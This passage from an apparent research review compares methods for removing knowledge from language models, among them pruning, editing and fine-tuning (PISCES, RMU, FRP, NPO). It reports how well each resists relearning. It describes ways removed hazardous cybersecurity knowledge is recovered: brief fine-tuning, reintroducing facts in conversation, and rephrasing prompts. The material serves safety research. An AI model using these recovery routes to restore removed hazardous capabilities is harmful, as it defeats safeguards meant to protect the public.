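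| Method | Gemma: target | Similar subjects | Target after retraining | Llama: target | Similar subjects | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 52% | 25% | 59% | 101% |
| AlphaEdit | 25% | 40% | 80% | 74% | 77% | 102% |
| ELM | 15% | 54% | 85% | 21% | 71% | 103% |
| RMU | 22% | 77% | 79% | 8% | 87% | 93% |
| PISCES | 14% | 84% | 52% | 8% | 88% | 65% |

PISCES removed the targets about as well as the best alternative and did the least damage to similar subjects. On Llama, RMU nearly matched PISCES until retraining brought back almost everything RMU had removed. Retraining also reversed most of PISCES's effect, raising the score for the target from 8 to 65 per cent. On Gemma, MEMIT was just as resistant to retraining as PISCES, but only because it had badly damaged the model, which followed ordinary instructions about half as well as before.

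How well PISCES removes a concept depends on whether the autoencoder has learned a clear feature for it. Removal worked well for golf and baseball but poorly for uranium. PISCES needs less computation than RMU or ELM, provided someone has already trained autoencoders for the model.

### Fine-tuning and the return of removed facts

Retraining tests usually don't show whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it again from the retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes the two. They take a set of facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and try to remove them all. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model had lost the remaining facts, this training could not bring them back.

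They applied three methods, mainly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent on the target combined with ordinary training on retained text. They adjusted each method so that retained knowledge fell by at most 5 per cent. After the retraining, the models' scores on the remaining facts were at least 88 per cent of the original model's score after the same training. Removing the facts more forcefully didn't help much, and most of the years came back even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

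The result was different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger taught it random birthdays for invented names and then tried to remove them. RMU again failed, but the other two methods left a recovery rate below 35 per cent. That is close to the minimum, because a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31 per cent right after the same retraining. Many researchers test their methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors that the model also learns by fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well the methods remove older knowledge.

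Later research has mostly confirmed the weakness of fine-tuning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes this weakness to unlearning training that builds up neurons to suppress the target knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself in place. This resembles avoidance in image models. The paper's method, SSIUU, penalises the growth of this suppression.

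Some recent methods look much better until someone retrains the model. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention for TOFU, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, but both did worse after one pass of training on the removed material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports more success at resisting retraining. It found that retraining mainly reverses changes to the strongest directions in the model's activations, so its method also changes weaker ones. In Deeb and Roger's test on hazardous cybersecurity questions, this markedly reduced how much of the removed knowledge retraining recovered.

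An attacker can undo some methods without training anything. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a single exchange that reintroduced removed knowledge into the conversation completely undid SimNPO, another fine-tuning method, on 40 TOFU questions. This result may partly measure how readily the model repeats or builds on text it has just been given.

### Pruning and fine-tuning on the same models

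In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test that Pochinkov and Schoots had left out. They also propose a pruning method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets individual weights to zero. FRP gives a higher pruning score to large weights whose inputs are more active on text to forget than on text to keep, and subtracts a penalty for weights that matter to the text to keep. In their standard setting, it removes 3 per cent of the weights in each row of the feed-forward matrices.

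The comparison with retained text is essential. When Chen and colleagues scored weights only by their size and their activity on the text to forget, the model became useless. ConceptPrune checks against plain prompts for the same reason.

Researchers removed the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and measured extraction strength. A value of 0.4 means the model can reproduce the last 40 per cent of an answer when given the rest, so lower is better. They then trained each model for one more pass, either on retained material alone or on retained and removed material together. NPO is a fine-tuning method that makes the model less likely to give the removed answers.

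| Method | After removal | After training on retained material | After training on both | Usefulness after removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the authors | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Selective pruning | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| FRP | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

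The top row shows a model that had never learned about the authors, a control that most tests on image models lack. Training on both kinds of material taught this model very little about them, so the large rises in the other rows must come mostly from knowledge that the removal left behind. Both pruning methods left less of that knowledge than NPO did, and reduced usefulness about as much.

Pruning's advantage was smaller on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on retained material, NPO had an extraction strength of 0.11, slightly better (lower) than the 0.13 for a version of FRP with a similar starting point. NPO also kept more of the model's usefulness (0.66 against 0.56). FRP did better only when the training included the removed authors, scoring 0.20 against NPO's 0.28.

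Given Deeb and Roger's results, TOFU may make every method in the table look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues also tested older knowledge, using hazardous cybersecurity questions and Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The original model answered 58 per cent correctly. After RMU, training on retained material raised the score from 48 to 55 per cent. The same training left the score at 51 per cent after selective pruning and at 42 to 43 per cent after FRP. However, FRP cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 79 to 67 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not report training this model on the removed material.

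### Where language and image models agree

Training on unrelated material can undo RMU, a fine-tuning method for language models, much as it brought back the celebrities that ESD had removed from image models by fine-tuning. In both kinds of model, pruning single weights did less damage for the same effect than pruning whole neurons, although the neuron versions used different scoring methods.

Results from pruned language models also support the prediction that a pruned image model would regain a removed concept more readily from training on that concept than from unrelated training. Chen and colleagues give the same reason for their results: retained material barely activates the inputs of the pruned weights. On the smaller Llama, training that included the removed material raised FRP's extraction strength about three times as much as training on retained material alone. ConceptPrune and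 P-ESD still need to be tested with both kinds of training.

Concepts removed from Llama with MEMIT and AlphaEdit came back completely when Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the model on text about the target. UCE's removals in image models didn't survive training on examples of the target either, though they often survived training on other subjects. This difference in training may explain why editing seems less durable in language models. MEMIT also changes individual facts, so it can leave other facts about the same subject untouched.

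Adversarial prompts matter less in research on language models than in research on image models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left them out because they had almost no effect in preliminary tests. However, the rephrasing attack by Patil and colleagues shows that rewording a prompt can recover information that ROME was used to delete.

None of these studies compares all three families on one model. Chen and colleagues compared pruning with fine-tuning, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared editing with fine-tuning, as did *Editing as Unlearning* (2025). The Chen and Gur-Arieh studies both include RMU, but with different targets and measures, so their results can't be combined to rank pruning against editing. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 would suit a direct comparison, because the autoencoders that PISCES needs already exist for them. Running FRP, PISCES and RMU on either model, followed by Deeb and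 Roger's test, would show whether pruning or editing removes more of what the model learned in its original training.
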